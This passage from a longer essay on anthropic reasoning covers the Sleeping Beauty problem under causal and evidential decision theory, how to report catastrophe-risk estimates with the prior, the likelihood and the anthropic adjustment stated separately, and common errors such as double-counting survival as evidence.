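| Causal decision theory | Certain loss possible | No certain loss |
| Evidential decision theory | No certain loss | Certain loss possible |

The two safe combinations lead to the same bets, so someone watching Beauty bet could not tell which she was using. Briggs finds the same pairing when measuring how inaccurate Beauty's beliefs are. Adding up the inaccuracy over all her wakings favours 1/3, and averaging it over the wakings in each outcome favours 1/2, much as with Armstrong's total and average welfare.

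Later work weakens the case for the evidential pairing. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, describes a variant in which Beauty can be certain to lose under evidential decision theory whether she says 1/2 or 1/3. His argument requires her choice to be evidence about what she would do in situations symmetrical but not identical to hers, which a defender of evidential decision theory could deny. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that when the payoffs from separate decisions add up, causal decision theory always gives the highest expected total if combined with 1/3, but not always if combined with 1/2. The result doesn't cover games in which the payoff depends on the combination of Beauty's choices, and one such game seems to favour 1/2.

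Briggs also has an argument for 1/3 that doesn't rely on bets. Suppose a friend of Beauty's rolls a die to decide whether she will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The colour she sees is not evidence about the coin, but under the rule Briggs pairs with evidential decision theory, seeing either colour lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. This is the flaw Isaacs and colleagues found in Compartmentalized Conditionalization. Briggs's rule also isn't quite SSA, because it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 when Beauty learns it is Monday, whereas SSA with both wakings in the reference class would raise it to 2/3.

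For catastrophe rates, these results favour SIA only slightly. Beauty's problem arises because she makes the same decision more than once without knowing which occasion it is. A risk assessor on Earth makes her decision once, so causal and evidential decision theory will usually recommend the same action. Her disagreement with someone who uses SSA concerns future people and people on other planets, who aren't making her decision.

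### How to report an estimate

An assessor's readers may not share her view of anthropics, so she should show them how much of her estimate depends on it. For the three-year world, her report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior | Yearly risk of 1/2 or 1/10, equally probable |
| Expected yearly risk before counting survival | 30.0% |
| Likelihood of surviving the first year | 0.5 at the high rate, 0.9 at the low rate |
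| Expected yearly risk after counting survival | 24.3% |
| Anthropic adjustment to the expected rate under SSA | Add 1.6 points |
| Adjustment if survival is no evidence | Add 5.7 points |
| Prices at which the choice matters | 24% to 30% of the loss |

For a real hazard, the analyst would need to explain her prior, including any evidence for it that doesn't depend on our survival, such as asteroid surveys or physical models. She should give the prior and the likelihood separately so that a reader with a different prior can redo the calculation.

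She should also state both the observed frequency and the length of the record. Thomas illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. After 20 tosses, the hypothesis that the coin is fair has about two-thirds as much support as the hypothesis that its chance of heads is 40%. After 400 tosses, it has less than 1/3,000 as much. A table giving only the frequency would make the two records look equally informative.

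The assessor should list the anthropic adjustment on its own line, with the assumptions behind it. If she uses SSA, she should say who is in the reference class and how many future people she expects. If she raises the observed frequency because of the anthropic shadow, she should state the lethality she assumed. Readers can then remove the adjustment if they reject it, and they won't apply it twice if they accept it.

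### Common errors

People often count survival as evidence twice. Suppose an assessor asks experts in 2026 how dangerous a nuclear standoff is and uses their answer as her prior. The experts already know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. If their odds of 90 to 1 for low risk include that fact and she updates on it again by a factor of 90, she will get 8,100 to 1. The same can happen with forecasts of AI catastrophe, because forecasters know that they have survived so far. She should ask the experts what they took into account, or start from evidence that doesn't include survival.

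Correcting twice can also make an estimate too high. Someone might raise the estimated frequency of past eruptions because of the anthropic shadow and then shorten humanity's expected future because of the doomsday argument. No single version of SSA supports both corrections, because they need different reference classes.

The opposite mistake is to ignore the evidence in a long safe record. In a version of the three-year world with no time limit, ten safe years would lower the expected yearly risk from 30% to 10.1%. Someone who thought she had learned nothing from those years would pay up to about three times too much for protection, and the extra money could have gone towards reducing a more serious danger. She could also make more dangerous choices, like the player who would swap the gun she had survived for the other one to gain a penny.

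Survival can also mislead people into treating past luck as protection. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* compares a civilisation that deflects incoming asteroids with one that does nothing. As long as neither is hit, both will judge their strategy a success. But survival is very weak evidence that doing nothing works. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a deadly impact each century. A civilisation without defences has a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries, and one with perfect defences is certain to. Surviving ten centuries therefore favours perfect defences over none by only 1.1 to 1. Only the civilisation that deflects asteroids also learns how often they approach.

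A reader of Turchin's essay on anthropic fragility makes a related distinction between dangers that miss and dangers that leave damage. A tank that enemy fire happened to miss in a dozen battles is in no worse condition for the next one, though it is no better protected. A plane full of holes may still be flying but be unable to land. Before an assessor projects a safe record into the future, she should find out whether past dangers missed us or left damage. She might learn this by inspecting whatever kept us alive, but not by counting the years of survival.
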